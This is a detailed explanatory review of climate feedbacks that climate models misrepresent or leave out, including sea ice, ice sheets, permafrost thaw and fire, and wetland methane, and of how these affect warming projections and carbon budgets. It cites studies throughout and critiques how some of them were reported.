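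Two patterns accounted for 98.7% of the variance in global warming among the models. In one, the models that warm more do so everywhere, especially near the poles. In the other, the extra warming is concentrated in the tropics. Differences in the ice-albedo feedback explained the disagreement in polar regions, and differences in the water-vapour feedback explained most of it elsewhere. The models' clouds also differed greatly, but other processes tended to cancel the effect.

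That seems to contradict the usual finding that clouds are the main reason models disagree. The difference arises partly because Hu and colleagues count water vapour separately from the lapse rate, even though the two partly offset each other. Their method also makes it hard to separate cause and effect, because it compares the total warming from each process rather than its strength per degree of warming. A model that warms a lot because of its clouds will lose more ice and hold more water vapour, so ice loss and water vapour will both appear to explain its warming. The study is good evidence about where models disagree, but weaker evidence that clouds matter less than researchers thought.

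### Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice is the best-known case of a change that happened faster than models simulated. *Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) compared observations of September ice, when the extent is smallest, with 13 models. From 1953 to 2006, the ice shrank by 7.8% per decade, compared with 2.5% in the model average. No simulation matched the observed rate. Over the better-measured satellite period, 1979–2006, the observed rate was 9.1% and the model average was 4.3%, and five of 29 simulations came close to the observed rate. The observed ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the average projection.

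Stroeve and colleagues suggested that the models might respond too weakly to greenhouse gases. Most of the models lacked a realistic mix of ice thicknesses, and the two that best matched the satellite record had more sophisticated ice models. They also suggested that natural variability might have sped up the loss. Unusual winds between 1989 and 1995 had pushed much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, leaving thinner ice that melted more easily.

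Later observations give some support to the second explanation. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) reports no significant trend in September ice since 2007, although a typical minimum is now 34% below the early 1980s average. If natural variability can hide the decline for almost two decades, it could also have exaggerated the decline before then.

The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) put the 2026 minimum Arctic sea ice extent at 4.60 million square kilometres, tied with 2008, 2010 and 2025 for tenth lowest. The 20 lowest minimums have all come in the last 20 years, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). The summer of 2026 was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean even though global temperatures were at or near record highs. Ice extent ranked lower at other times of year. The winter maximum in March 2026 was 14.29 million square kilometres,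 the smallest in the 48-year satellite record, although ICCI's *Record-Low 2026 Arctic Sea Ice Maximum* (2026) describes it as essentially tied with 2025. On 25 November, three of the four main analyses showed the lowest extent for that date, according to Thoman's *Late November 2026 Arctic Climate Update* (2026).

Newer models simulate Arctic sea ice loss better than older ones, but not always for the right reasons. *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6* (Notz and the SIMIP Community, 2020) tested 40 CMIP6 models against the observed record for 1979–2014. In that record, about 2.7 square metres of September ice disappeared for every tonne of carbon dioxide people emitted. Allowing for natural variability, 28 of the models gave a plausible figure for ice loss per tonne, but only 11 gave a plausible figure for ice loss per degree of global warming.

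The models tended to lose too little ice for the amount they warmed, so those that lost ice at a realistic rate tended to warm too much. This suggests that the ice in many models is not sensitive enough to temperature, which would make their ice-albedo feedback too weak. In CMIP5 models, Arctic sea ice contributes an average of 0.13 to the global feedback, less than any of the three observational estimates above. The IPCC cautions that natural variability may explain some of the mismatch, since models run many times from slightly different starting conditions sometimes lose ice as fast as was observed.

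### Antarctic sea ice

Around Antarctica, the models erred in the opposite direction. They simulated a slow decline, but the real ice hardly changed for decades. Only five of the 15 models that Stroeve and colleagues examined came within 20% of the observed average summer extent. The IPCC concluded that the southern ice-albedo feedback was presumably too strong in the models. It still judged that models and observations agreed overall, because the Southern Hemisphere contributes only about a quarter of the global feedback and the Arctic error went the other way.

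Then the Antarctic sea ice began to shrink rapidly, starting in 2015 according to the Australian Antarctic Division. The models had predicted neither the long stable period nor the sudden drop. The four lowest winter maximums on record were all in the past four years. Xinhua's *Antarctic sea ice hits record low in October* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the ice covered 12% less area than the long-term average, a record low for that time of year. October is spring in Antarctica, so losing ice then lets the sea absorb much more sunlight than losing it in midwinter would.

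Scientists link the decline in Antarctic sea ice to a warmer upper ocean and changes in winds, but do not fully understand it. In Tandon (2026), *‘Concerning’ low sea ice persists as Antarctic hits third-lowest winter peak*, the polar scientist Lettie Roach says the human contribution is less clear than in the Arctic, and that scientists need more years of observations to tell whether the shift will last. If the shift does last, the case that the southern feedback is weaker than models simulate no longer holds.

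### Does Arctic sea ice have a tipping point?

The idea that Arctic ice could pass a point of no return comes from very simple climate models. Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers each published an energy-balance model in 1969. These models calculate an average temperature for each latitude from the sunlight it absorbs, the heat it radiates and the heat that flows in from neighbouring latitudes. They put ice wherever the temperature is below a set threshold.

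In later versions of these models, warming at first shrinks the polar ice cap gradually. A large cap reflects enough sunlight to keep its centre cold, but as the cap shrinks, heat from the dark water around it reaches the middle. Below a critical size, a tiny amount of extra warming melts the whole cap. The exposed ocean then absorbs so much sunlight that the ice returns only after the climate has cooled well below the temperature at which it disappeared.

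More complete models include the seasons, and winter changes the result. The sun stays down for months then, so the colour of the surface makes no difference. Without ice to insulate it, the ocean quickly loses the extra heat it absorbed in summer. New ice also grows fast, because heat escapes more easily through thin ice than thick ice. When modellers removed all the summer ice from such a model, it grew back within a few years. When they raised carbon dioxide and then lowered it, the summer ice retreated and recovered roughly in step with the temperature.

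Observations fit this better than they fit the simple models. The area of Arctic sea ice in September has fallen roughly in proportion to global warming and to total carbon dioxide emissions, with no sign of a threshold so far. ICCI's *Low Emissions Can Preserve Central Arctic Sea Ice* describes a study of CMIP6 models, which found that ice loss in the central Arctic could level off around 2060 if emissions are low.

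The summer ice could disappear even though it has no tipping point. In the vast majority of CMIP6 simulations, September ice first falls below one million square kilometres before 2050 under each of four emissions scenarios. The loss adds to warming for as long as it lasts. In CMIP5 models under high emissions, the ice-albedo feedback keeps about the same strength throughout this century and weakens only after 2100, when less snow and ice remain to melt.

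### Ice sheets that stay the same size

Most CMIP models keep the area and height of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets fixed however warm the simulated climate becomes, so ordinary projections leave out the slow change in albedo as the ice sheets shrink. Detailed climate models are very difficult to run for the thousands of years that an ice sheet takes to adjust.

Keeping ice sheets fixed in models probably matters little for projected warming by 2100, because the ice sheets will still cover most of their present area. It matters far more for sea level, which scientists project separately. Over the next few centuries, cooling from meltwater may outweigh the warming from losing bright ice. In one simulation, meltwater reduced global warming by about 0.2 °C after 1,000 years, while other work found no net effect. Models with fixed ice sheets could therefore project slightly too much warming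 over the next few centuries.

The evidence that shrinking ice sheets eventually add to warming comes from simulations of past climates. These climates are warmer when modellers remove the Antarctic ice sheet or shrink the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. The IPCC estimates that 7 to 13 °C of warming could eventually leave Antarctica free of ice, but it found too few simulations to say how strong the ice-sheet feedback is or when it would switch from dampening warming to amplifying it.

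## How do climate models represent carbon from thawing permafrost?

Most climate models leave out the carbon in permafrost. Permafrost contains the remains of plants that froze before they had fully rotted. When it thaws, microbes break these remains down and give off carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming.

The store is very large. Schädel, Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *Permafrost and wildfire carbon emissions indicate need for additional action*, put the carbon in northern permafrost soils at 1,460 to 1,600 billion tonnes, about two-thirds of it within three metres of the surface. That is roughly double the carbon now in the air, according to Schädel, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Earth system models must include permafrost carbon processes*. (A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The figures below are for carbon unless they specify carbon dioxide.)

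Only a small part of the carbon in permafrost regions is likely to be released this century. Much of it lies in soil that already thaws every summer, and newly thawed carbon can take decades or centuries to decompose. Published estimates of the release by 2100 range from under 20 billion tonnes to over 200 billion, or roughly 1% to 13% of the total.

### From warmer air to carbon dioxide and methane

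A model that includes permafrost carbon divides the soil beneath each grid cell into layers and calculates how heat moves down through them. Surface cover makes a big difference because snow keeps winter cold out of the ground, and moss and dead leaves keep out summer heat. Ice in the soil also slows the warming, because melting it uses up heat.

The top layer of soil, called the active layer, thaws each summer and freezes again in winter. In a warmer climate the summer thaw reaches deeper, and microbes can decompose carbon that has been frozen for thousands of years. Most models assume that, at a given temperature, a set fraction of the carbon in each soil layer decomposes per year. This fraction rises with temperature and is close to zero in frozen soil. Few models simulate the microbes, although doing so greatly improves predictions of how fast soil carbon breaks down.

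Which gas thawing permafrost releases depends on how wet the soil is. Drier soil mostly gives off carbon dioxide. Waterlogged soil contains little oxygen, so microbes there produce more methane, which traps far more heat per tonne. Most models project that the land will dry out after it thaws, but field observations show that some thawed ground floods and forms new lakes, while elsewhere water drains away through new channels.

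In *IPSL-Perm-LandN*, Gaillard, Cadule and colleagues (2026) describe adding these processes to a French climate model. They divided the soil carbon into layers, added the insulating effect of moss and litter, and simulated how repeated freezing and thawing churns carbon into deeper soil. They also added nitrogen, because a shortage of it limits plant growth. The model's permafrost soils now hold 1,006 billion tonnes of carbon in the top three metres, which agrees with estimates based on observations. The earlier version, used for CMIP6, had only about 50 billion tonnes available to release.

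### Extra plant growth

Northern plants grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide and summers are longer. Thawing soil also releases nitrogen that fertilizes them. The carbon the plants take up can offset some or all of the carbon the soil loses.

McGuire, Lawrence and colleagues (2018), in *Dependence of the evolution of carbon dynamics in the northern permafrost region*, ran five land models up to 2299 to compare the two effects. The table gives the average change in carbon across the models, in billion tonnes, with the range in brackets.

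| Change from 2010 to 2299 | Moderate emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | +3 (−67 to +70) | −341 (−652 to −74) |
| Plants | +69 (−3 to +175) | +132 (+10 to +363) |
| Total | +71 (+8 to +244) | −208 (−641 to +167) |

The permafrost region gained carbon in all five models with moderate emissions. With very high emissions, it lost carbon in four of them, but substantial losses came only after 2100.

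The models may overestimate these gains. In the three models that McGuire and colleagues examined more closely, an extra 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide increased plant growth by between 1.9% and 15.4%. The lowest figure came from the only one of the three in which a shortage of nitrogen limited plants' carbon uptake. Most of the field experiments that could show which response is realistic took place in temperate forests, much further south. The five models also started with an average of 126 billion tonnes of carbon in northern plants, more than twice the 55 billion estimated from observations.

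Even if the permafrost region as a whole goes on absorbing carbon, adding permafrost carbon to a model that lacks it would usually raise the projected warming. Models without permafrost carbon still simulate northern plants, and many project a strong increase in plant growth. They therefore already include most of the carbon gain from plants but none of the loss from permafrost.

The permafrost region now absorbs about as much carbon dioxide as it releases, according to Brovkin, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) in *Permafrost and Freshwater Systems in the Arctic as Tipping Elements*. It is uncertain when the region will start to release more than it absorbs. In *Net release of CO2 from thawing permafrost soil carbon*, Xi, Ciais and colleagues (2026) used a model that includes carbon more than three metres down, which current Earth system models leave out. They project that northern land will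 become a net source of carbon dioxide in the 2050s, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How a new permafrost climate model fits a dangerous pattern*.

### How many models include permafrost carbon

The IPCC's 2021 report compared the carbon cycles of 11 Earth system models, only two of which included permafrost carbon. Both used the same land model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. None of the CMIP5 models included permafrost carbon.

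Most climate models don't simulate carbon release from thawing permafrost, so the IPCC added a separate estimate for it to its assessment of carbon feedbacks. It estimated that permafrost will release 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of global warming, with a range of 3 to 41. Schädel, Gasser and colleagues quote the average as 22. The IPCC had low confidence in the timing and size of the release.

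Carbon from thawing permafrost has a fairly small effect on temperature. The IPCC's best estimate is that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45 °C. At that rate, the central estimate of 18 billion tonnes of carbon adds about 0.03 °C to each degree of warming, and the high estimate of 41 billion tonnes adds about 0.07 °C. Earlier studies cited by McGuire and colleagues found that permafrost could add up to 0.27 °C by 2100 and 0.42 °C by 2300 if people made little or no effort to cut emissions.

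Permafrost carbon should play a bigger role in CMIP7 because modellers plan to rely more on emissions-driven runs, but it is not yet clear how many of the new models include it. The upgraded French model includes gradual thaw, but not yet collapsing ground or the effects of fire on permafrost.

### When the ground collapses

Some permafrost is more than 20% ice. When that ice melts, the ground loses its support and can sink or slide within a few years, exposing soil metres below the surface. *A Review of Abrupt Permafrost Thaw* (Webb, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) defines abrupt thaw as thaw that causes a substantial and lasting change within a few decades. Gradual thaw moves down from the surface and affects only centimetres to a few metres of ground over a similar period.

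Abrupt thaw often sustains itself locally. Meltwater collects in a hollow and forms a dark lake, which absorbs sunlight and warms the ground beneath, so the lake grows deeper and wider. On slopes, melting ice can set off landslides that keep cutting farther into the hillside.

Earth system models can't simulate any of this, because they treat the soil in a grid cell as a stack of flat layers that warms from the top, whereas a collapse depends on how ice, water and slopes vary from place to place. A landslide may be a hundred metres across, while a grid cell in the French model averages 157 kilometres. Maps of underground ice are also poor.

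Leaving ground collapse out of a model can greatly change its projection of thaw. Models had projected that the icy lowlands of northeast Siberia would stay frozen beyond 2100 even with very high emissions. Nitzbon, Westermann and colleagues (2020), in *Fast response of cold ice-rich permafrost in northeast Siberia*, added the processes that make ground collapse and found widespread thaw under the same scenario. With moderate warming, other processes in the model stabilized the ground and limited the thaw.

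*Carbon release through abrupt permafrost thaw* (Turetsky, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) contains the first estimate of abrupt thaw for the whole Arctic that covered lakes, wetlands and hillsides together. The researchers divided the vulnerable land into types, used observations to estimate how much of each type would collapse and later recover, and multiplied the areas by measured rates of carbon loss. They did not use an Earth system model. Abrupt thaw would probably affect less than a fifth of the permafrost region, but that land contains up to half of the region's carbon.

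Turetsky and colleagues estimated that with very high emissions, abrupt thaw would release 80 ± 19 billion tonnes of carbon by 2300. That is about 40% as much as gradual thaw, but it would cause a similar amount of warming because a larger share of it comes out as methane. They allowed for lakes draining and plants growing back, both of which reduce the total. They found that with moderate emissions, abrupt thaw would probably cancel out the net carbon gain in the models that simulate only gradual thaw.

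### Fire on frozen ground

Fire burns off the moss and dead plants that insulate permafrost, so the ground thaws faster. In peatlands in western Canada, new bogs formed in collapsing ground almost three times as fast after fires. In northern Alaska, researchers found nine times as much collapse on burned land as on unburned land.

Northern fires also burn soil, which can account for 80–90% of the carbon they release. Global models usually simulate only the burning of plants and litter above ground. Schädel, Gasser and colleagues report that this makes the models underestimate northern fire emissions by about a factor of ten.

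But a fire can also cool the climate by removing trees that shade the snow, so the land reflects more sunlight. *Alaska Fires Warm the Planet While Canada Fires Cool It* (2026) reports that in a 19-year study of North American fires, this cooling outweighed the warming in Canada but not in Alaska, where fires thaw more carbon-rich permafrost. The study, *Climate impacts from North American boreal forest fires*, did not include ground that collapses after a fire, so it may underestimate the warming where permafrost is rich in ice.

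### The effect on the carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a given level. In 2026, Schädel, Gasser and colleagues published the first estimate of how much abrupt thaw and fire together reduce it. They used OSCAR, a simple, fast model that approximates more complex ones. It already reproduced the gradual thaw simulated by four detailed land models. The researchers then added abrupt thaw, soil burning, and the extra thaw that follows fires, one at a time.

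The table gives the reduction in the budget from 2025 onwards, in billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The ± figures are one standard deviation.

| Process | Budget for 1.5 °C | Budget for 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual thaw | 37 ± 30 | 83 ± 58 |
| Abrupt thaw | 35 ± 19 | 72 ± 24 |
| Fire, including thaw after fires | 51 ± 23 | 103 ± 32 |
| All together | 124 ± 62 | 258 ± 96 |

Gradual thaw, abrupt thaw and fire together reduce the carbon budget by 25% for 1.5 °C and 17% for 2 °C, with standard deviations of 12 and 7 percentage points. A Woodwell Climate Research Center press release, *Unaccounted emissions from abrupt permafrost thaw and wildfires*, attributes the whole reduction to abrupt thaw and fire, but gradual thaw accounts for about 30% of it. Official budgets already allow for gradual thaw, so the additional reduction is 87 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C and 175 billion for 2 °C. These amounts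 are 29% and 15% of the budgets that the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly scientific assessment, gave for 2025 onwards.

Two assumptions matter most. The first is that abrupt thaw speeds up with warming at the same rate as gradual thaw. Schädel, Gasser and colleagues call this a reasonable first step because nobody knows the true rate. The second is that the area burned each year grows in proportion to global warming, at the same rate across the whole north. The researchers based that rate on 12 publications, whose results varied widely.

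The study uses the same land types and emission rates as the 2020 estimate of abrupt thaw, so it doesn't independently support that estimate. If those inputs are wrong, both results are wrong in the same direction. The standard deviations don't account for this risk because they reflect only differences between the four land models, the emissions scenarios and the settings that the researchers tried.

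Other errors could make the results too low or too high. OSCAR starts with 389 to 691 billion tonnes of frozen carbon, less than most estimates, so its emissions could be too low. It also can't separate carbon that thaws gradually from carbon exposed by collapse or fire, so it might count some carbon twice. The model takes changes in land reflectivity from the emissions scenarios, which leaves out the cooling from snow on burned land. *What changes for climate targets when permafrost emissions are included?*, an article about the study, calls the assumptions conservative, but I don't think the study shows that.

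Permafrost emissions are sometimes compared with those of a large country. Schädel, Gasser and colleagues project that permafrost emissions will equal 7 to 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, compared with 6.2 billion for the United States in 2023. The permafrost figure is overstated because their conversion to carbon dioxide gives methane more weight the closer to 2100 it is emitted, and much more weight than the usual 100-year measure does. The budget figures do not have this problem because OSCAR calculates the warming from each gas directly.

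Including abrupt thaw and fire raises the central estimate to 63 billion tonnes of carbon per degree of warming, with the middle half of results between 35 and 73. By the earlier arithmetic, this carbon adds about 0.1 °C to each further degree of warming, before counting methane. Abernethy and Poulter (2026) report in *Warming-Induced Emissions* that permafrost, wildfires, wetlands and fresh waters together could add 0.2 to 0.4 °C by 2100.

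### Is permafrost a methane bomb?

In 2013 the IPCC described permafrost carbon as a relatively slow feedback that would act over hundreds of years. A copy of that chapter, MetLink's *Carbon and Other Biogeochemical Cycles* (2020), gives upper limits of 250 billion tonnes of carbon released as carbon dioxide and 5 billion tonnes as methane by 2100. Scientists have found little support for the popular idea that permafrost will suddenly release enormous amounts of methane once warming passes some threshold.

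In *No respite from permafrost-thaw impacts* (2024), Nitzbon, Schneider von Deimling and colleagues reviewed the processes that can speed up thaw and examined whether any could make it self-sustaining across the whole Arctic. They found several that do so locally or regionally, such as growing lakes and the loss of forest to fire, but none that would affect all permafrost at once. Temperature, ice content and vegetation vary by area, so different places reach their thresholds at different times. Together, these local losses rise roughly in step with global warming. According to the Alfred Wegener Institute's press release *Thawing permafrost*, all of the permafrost would be gone at 5 to 6 °C of warming.

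The feedback also appears too small to cause a runaway release. For thaw to sustain itself by raising global temperature, each degree of warming would have to release enough carbon to cause another degree. The carbon dioxide in the 2026 estimate would cause about a tenth of a degree, and methane is unlikely to make up the difference.

In OSCAR, only 2.3% of the carbon from gradual thaw is released as methane, but methane accounts for 75–88% of the warming effect of emissions from abrupt thaw. The wetness of thawed ground is therefore one of the most important things for models to get right.

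Nitzbon and colleagues point out that the lack of a global threshold also means no amount of warming is safe for permafrost, because every additional fraction of a degree thaws more of it.

The conclusion is also less certain over longer periods. Brovkin and colleagues agree that global thaw is gradual in today's simulations, but warn that soils and plants take centuries to adjust, so a larger shift could come later. As the last ice age ended, atmospheric carbon dioxide made three jumps of 10 to 12 parts per million, each during a period of abrupt warming. They consider sudden permafrost thaw a plausible cause. Each jump would have required about 50 billion tonnes of carbon, released over a century or so, which is within the range researchers now project for this century.

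Permafrost also lies under the shallow Arctic seas, where it holds perhaps another 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon. Seawater there is already near 0 °C for most of the year, and the frozen layer thaws mainly from below, through heat from Earth's interior. Brovkin and colleagues expect this thaw to take millennia.

On land, the losses will continue after people stop adding carbon dioxide to the air. *Continued permafrost ecosystem carbon loss under net-zero and negative emissions* (2025) describes simulations in which the active layer averaged about 1.5 times deeper while carbon dioxide was falling than while it was rising. Even if the ground freezes again, the lost carbon will not return on any timescale that matters to people, because it took thousands of years to build up.

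## Which other carbon and methane feedbacks are missing or incomplete?

Wetlands, lakes, rivers and wildfires also give off more greenhouse gas as the climate warms. Scientists call these releases, and those from permafrost, warming-induced emissions. Warming also changes how much carbon plants, soils and oceans absorb. They take up about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, so even a modest change affects how much stays in the air. Earth system models simulate this uptake but disagree about its future, and very few simulate wetland methane.

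### Methane from wetlands and fresh waters

Wetlands cover nearly 8% of the world's land and produce 20–30% of all methane emissions, according to *Natural Methane Emissions Feedbacks in MAGICC v. 7.6* (Sloughter, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025). Warmth speeds up the microbes that make the methane. It can also help wetland plants grow, which gives the microbes more to feed on. Heavier rain can expand wetlands. In the north, the soil thaws earlier in spring, so the microbes stay active for longer. ICCI's *Methane Released from Sub-Arctic North American Wetlands Could Triple by 2100* (2023) describes a study in which methane emissions from wetlands across Canada and the northern United States triple by the end of the century if warming exceeds 3 to 4 °C.

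These changes amplify warming, but estimates of how much differ widely. In one model that Sloughter and colleagues examined, wetlands emit about 53 million more tonnes of methane a year for each degree of global warming. In another, they emit about 36 million more. A more recent study found little or no increase.

They then added the feedback to MAGICC, a simple, fast model (called an emulator) like OSCAR. They used an average of 30 million tonnes per degree, with a standard deviation of 13 million. This raised peak warming by between a few hundredths and a tenth of a degree, which is small but matters near a temperature limit. Of 311 emissions scenarios that previously had more than a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C, 82 no longer did.

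Lakes, ponds and rivers also release more methane as they warm, because microbes in the sediment produce more of it. Where ice cover lasts for less of the year, the gas has longer to escape.

*Warming of northern peatlands* reports that northern peatlands also absorb more carbon as they warm, but that they give off more methane too, and that the overall effect amplifies warming. The study estimates that each extra degree of peak warming would cut the remaining carbon budget by 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the IPCC's rate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, that is equivalent to less than 0.02 °C of warming.

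Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, so if warming stopped and wetland emissions levelled off, the extra methane in the air would soon level off too. Carbon dioxide from permafrost and fires would continue to build up.

### Wildfires beyond the permafrost

Hotter, drier weather lets forests burn more often and over larger areas. As a burned forest regrows, it usually reabsorbs the carbon it lost, which can take decades or longer. If fires become more frequent or severe, they add carbon to the air in the long run, because forests either have less time to recover or grow back thinner.

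Warming affects fire differently in wet and dry places. Wet forests contain plenty of fuel, so how much burns depends on how dry they get. Dry grasslands often have too little fuel to carry a large fire, and a drought that stunts the grass can reduce burning. Researchers expect fire to amplify warming globally, but a model needs to simulate plant growth well to get the size of the effect right.

### Adding up the four sources

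Abernethy, Poulter and eight colleagues estimate that permafrost, wildfires, wetlands and fresh waters together could add 0.2 to 0.4 °C of warming by 2100 (*Projected amplification of global warming by warming-induced greenhouse gas emissions*, 2026).

Monteverde, Abernethy and colleagues (2026) describe their method in the conference abstract *Future warming-induced emissions are substantial and poorly constrained*. For wetlands, fresh waters and fires, they used relationships from earlier research between global temperature and emissions. For permafrost, they used published emissions for each scenario. They ran MAGICC without these sources to get a baseline temperature for each year, calculated how much the sources would emit at those temperatures, and ran MAGICC again with the extra emissions. The added warming is the difference in temperature between the two runs.

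The table gives the published results for three standard scenarios. The ± figures are one standard deviation, and the uncertainty in the added warming is about ±0.2 °C. The 0.3 °C for the middle scenario comes from Gizmodo's *Overlooked Climate Feedback Loops Could Make Global Warming 30% Worse*, which describes it as the result if emissions continue at their current rate.

| Human emissions | Added warming by 2100 | Increase in post-2020 warming |
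|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.2 °C | 30% ± 30% |
| Middle (SSP2-4.5) | 0.3 °C | 25% ± 15% |
| Higher (SSP4-6.0) | 0.4 °C | 20% ± 10% |

With low emissions, the uncertainty is as large as the estimate, so the range runs from no added warming to a 60% increase. With higher emissions, these sources are much less likely to add nothing, because zero is two standard deviations below the central estimate.

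The percentages apply only to warming after 2020. The Weather Network's *Wildfires, permafrost thaw in Canada causing even more climate change* (2026) instead reports 20 to 30% more warming "over current estimates for this century", which readers could take to mean a projection of 3 °C should be almost 4 °C. The planet had warmed by roughly 1.2 °C by 2020, so measured against all the warming since pre-industrial times, the four sources add somewhat more than 10%.

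Pędłowski (2026), in the Portuguese-language blog post *A Terra entrou no modo autoforno*, attributes about half of the added warming to carbon dioxide and about half to methane. Pędłowski reports that the four sources release about 97 million more tonnes of methane a year for each degree of warming, and that permafrost and fires release about 7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The carbon dioxide figure is consistent with the result. If the planet warmed steadily by another 2 °C between 2020 and 2100, it would average 1 °C warmer than in 2020 over those 80 years. Permafrost and fires would then release an extra 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 560 billion tonnes in total. At the IPCC's rate, that would cause 0.25 °C of warming, more than half of the 0.4 °C in the higher scenario.

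The estimate could still be too low or too high. A single rerun leaves out the emissions that the added warming would cause. If each degree of warming leads to another 0.25 °C, repeated rounds would eventually increase warming by 33% rather than 25%, although slow sources would not reach that by 2100. On the other hand, MAGICC imitates complex models, some of which already simulate fire, so the study may count part of the fire carbon twice. The study also covers only sources that the team expected to emit more, so it does not estimate the combined effect of everything that models leave out, some of which would reduce warming.

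The results also changed before publication. Monteverde and colleagues gave preliminary figures of 0.2 °C for low emissions and 0.5 °C for higher emissions, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 °C. In June 2026, Environmental News Network's *A Missing Piece in Climate Models* reported that emissions from natural systems could add as much as 0.6 °C. The published study has a lower top estimate and twice the uncertainty.

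### Which projections leave these emissions out?

Slashdot's *Climate 'Feedback Loops' Could Worsen Global Warming By 30%, Study Finds* (2026) quotes The Guardian as saying that emissions from natural sources are "largely unaccounted for in climate projections". Which emissions are missing depends on the projection.

Most of the well-known projections come from concentration-driven runs, which include the effect of these emissions only if it is already in the prescribed concentrations. Modellers prepare those concentrations from emissions scenarios with an emulator, often MAGICC. Before version 7.6, MAGICC kept future natural methane emissions constant however much the planet warmed. Projections that used the older versions therefore leave out extra methane from wetlands and fresh waters, even if the climate model itself could simulate it.

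Carbon Brief's *How ‘carbon-cycle feedbacks’ could make global warming worse* (2020) explains that the concentrations used for the IPCC's 2013 report included a single best estimate of how carbon uptake would change, but not the uncertainty in that estimate.

Emissions-driven runs can include these sources, but few models do. Of the 11 Earth system models that the IPCC compared in 2021, five included fire and none included wetlands or fresh waters.

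The IPCC's carbon budgets are more complete, since they already allow for gradual permafrost thaw. Governments generally leave releases from wild land out of their national emissions reports, but that doesn't make a temperature projection wrong unless the projection leaves them out too.

### Less time to the Paris limits

Buma, Frumhoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that these uncounted releases shorten the time left before the world passes the Paris Agreement's temperature limits by 2 to 5 years, or up to about 25%. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, led the study, *Policy solutions to better assess progress toward Paris goals*. The 25% figure is large partly because little time is left. If 5 years is a quarter of the remaining time, the limit was only 20 years away.

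Environmental Defense Fund's *Hidden Emissions from Wetlands, Wildfires and Permafrost* estimates that thawing permafrost, northern forest fires and tropical wetlands could release up to 300 million more tonnes of carbon a year as carbon dioxide by 2050 under roughly today's policies. That equals 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the rate in the Abernethy study, less than 0.2 °C of further warming would cause that increase, and the world will probably warm by several times that before 2050. The Abernethy study therefore implies a much larger release, even though the two studies share four authors. *Hidden Emissions* counts fires only in northern forests, which could explain part of the difference.

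A larger comparison, the Warming-Induced Emissions Model Intercomparison Project (WIEMIP), is under way. Research groups run different land models with the same climate data and compare how much greenhouse gas the land releases in each. The data come from two climate models and cover five scenarios: three in which temperatures pass a target and later fall, one with very high warming, and one idealized case.

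*Warming-induced CO₂, CH₄ and N₂O emissions from land ecosystems and wildfire feedbacks* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from one of the models. In that model, warming made the land lose carbon overall because faster decay in the soil outweighed the extra plant growth. Fires, wetland methane and nitrous oxide from soils all increased. The Abernethy study did not include nitrous oxide, which is also a greenhouse gas. The other models may give different results, especially for plant growth.

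### Extra plant growth and the shortage of nitrogen

Extra carbon dioxide boosts plant growth, an effect called carbon dioxide fertilization. It is a response to carbon dioxide rather than to warming, but it dampens warming by removing some of the carbon people emit.

In *Land carbon response to positive, zero, and negative CO2 emissions*, Swann, Koven and colleagues (2026) estimate that land has absorbed 175 ± 50 billion tonnes of carbon since the Industrial Revolution, or about 24% of human emissions. Warming has sped up the decay of dead plants and soil carbon, but so far photosynthesis has increased more.

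A model that ignores nitrogen shortages will tend to exaggerate plant growth and so project too little warming. But it will also miss the nitrogen that warmer soil releases, which helps plants take back some of the carbon the soil loses. Carbon Brief notes that adding nitrogen to models tends to weaken carbon-cycle feedbacks overall.

Six of the ten Earth system models that Swann and colleagues compared account for limited nutrients. Only one of the six includes phosphorus, which plants need.

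Models may also underestimate photosynthesis because they simplify what happens inside a leaf. Knauer and colleagues (2023), in *Higher global gross primary productivity under future climate with more advanced representations of photosynthesis*, added three processes that models often omit: how plants adjust to the temperatures they grow in, how they move nitrogen to where the leaf needs it most, and how easily carbon dioxide moves through the leaf. With very high emissions, their model simulated up to 20% more photosynthesis by the end of the century with all three processes than without them.

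This is good evidence of a missing process that would reduce warming, but the effect on temperature would be much smaller than 20%. Plants soon release much of the carbon they absorb, and decaying leaves and wood release more. The extra growth lowers warming only to the extent that the carbon stays in wood or soil. Drought, heat and nutrient shortages may also limit growth more often as the planet warms.

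Other errors probably make models underestimate carbon losses. Swann and colleagues found that several of the ten models start with too little soil carbon, particularly in the far north. Total land carbon in the models ranges from 978 to 3,119 billion tonnes, compared with an IPCC estimate of 3,350 billion.

### How far the land and oceans could weaken

The oceans have absorbed slightly more of people's emissions than the land has. Warmer water holds less carbon dioxide, and warming the surface also slows the mixing that carries carbon into deep water. Both effects amplify warming. Model results differ much less on these effects than on the land's carbon response. Gizmodo reports that the Abernethy study counts the ocean's weakening uptake among the feedbacks that models represent relatively well.

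Climate change has already weakened both the land and ocean carbon sinks. Global Carbon Budget 2025 attributes about 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960 to this weakening.

Carbon Brief estimated how much projected warming could change because of uncertainty about future carbon uptake. It combined the CMIP5 climate models first with 12 carbon-cycle results from different modelling centres, then with 27 versions of one British model, each with different settings. The table shows average warming by 2100, with the full range in brackets.

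| Scenario | Fixed concentrations | 12 models | 27 versions of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP4.5 (moderate) | 2.5 °C (1.6–3.3) | 2.6 °C (1.5–3.8) | 2.6 °C (1.5–4.0) |
| RCP6.0 (fairly high) | 3.0 °C (2.3–3.9) | 3.1 °C (2.0–4.4) | 3.2 °C (2.1–5.0) |
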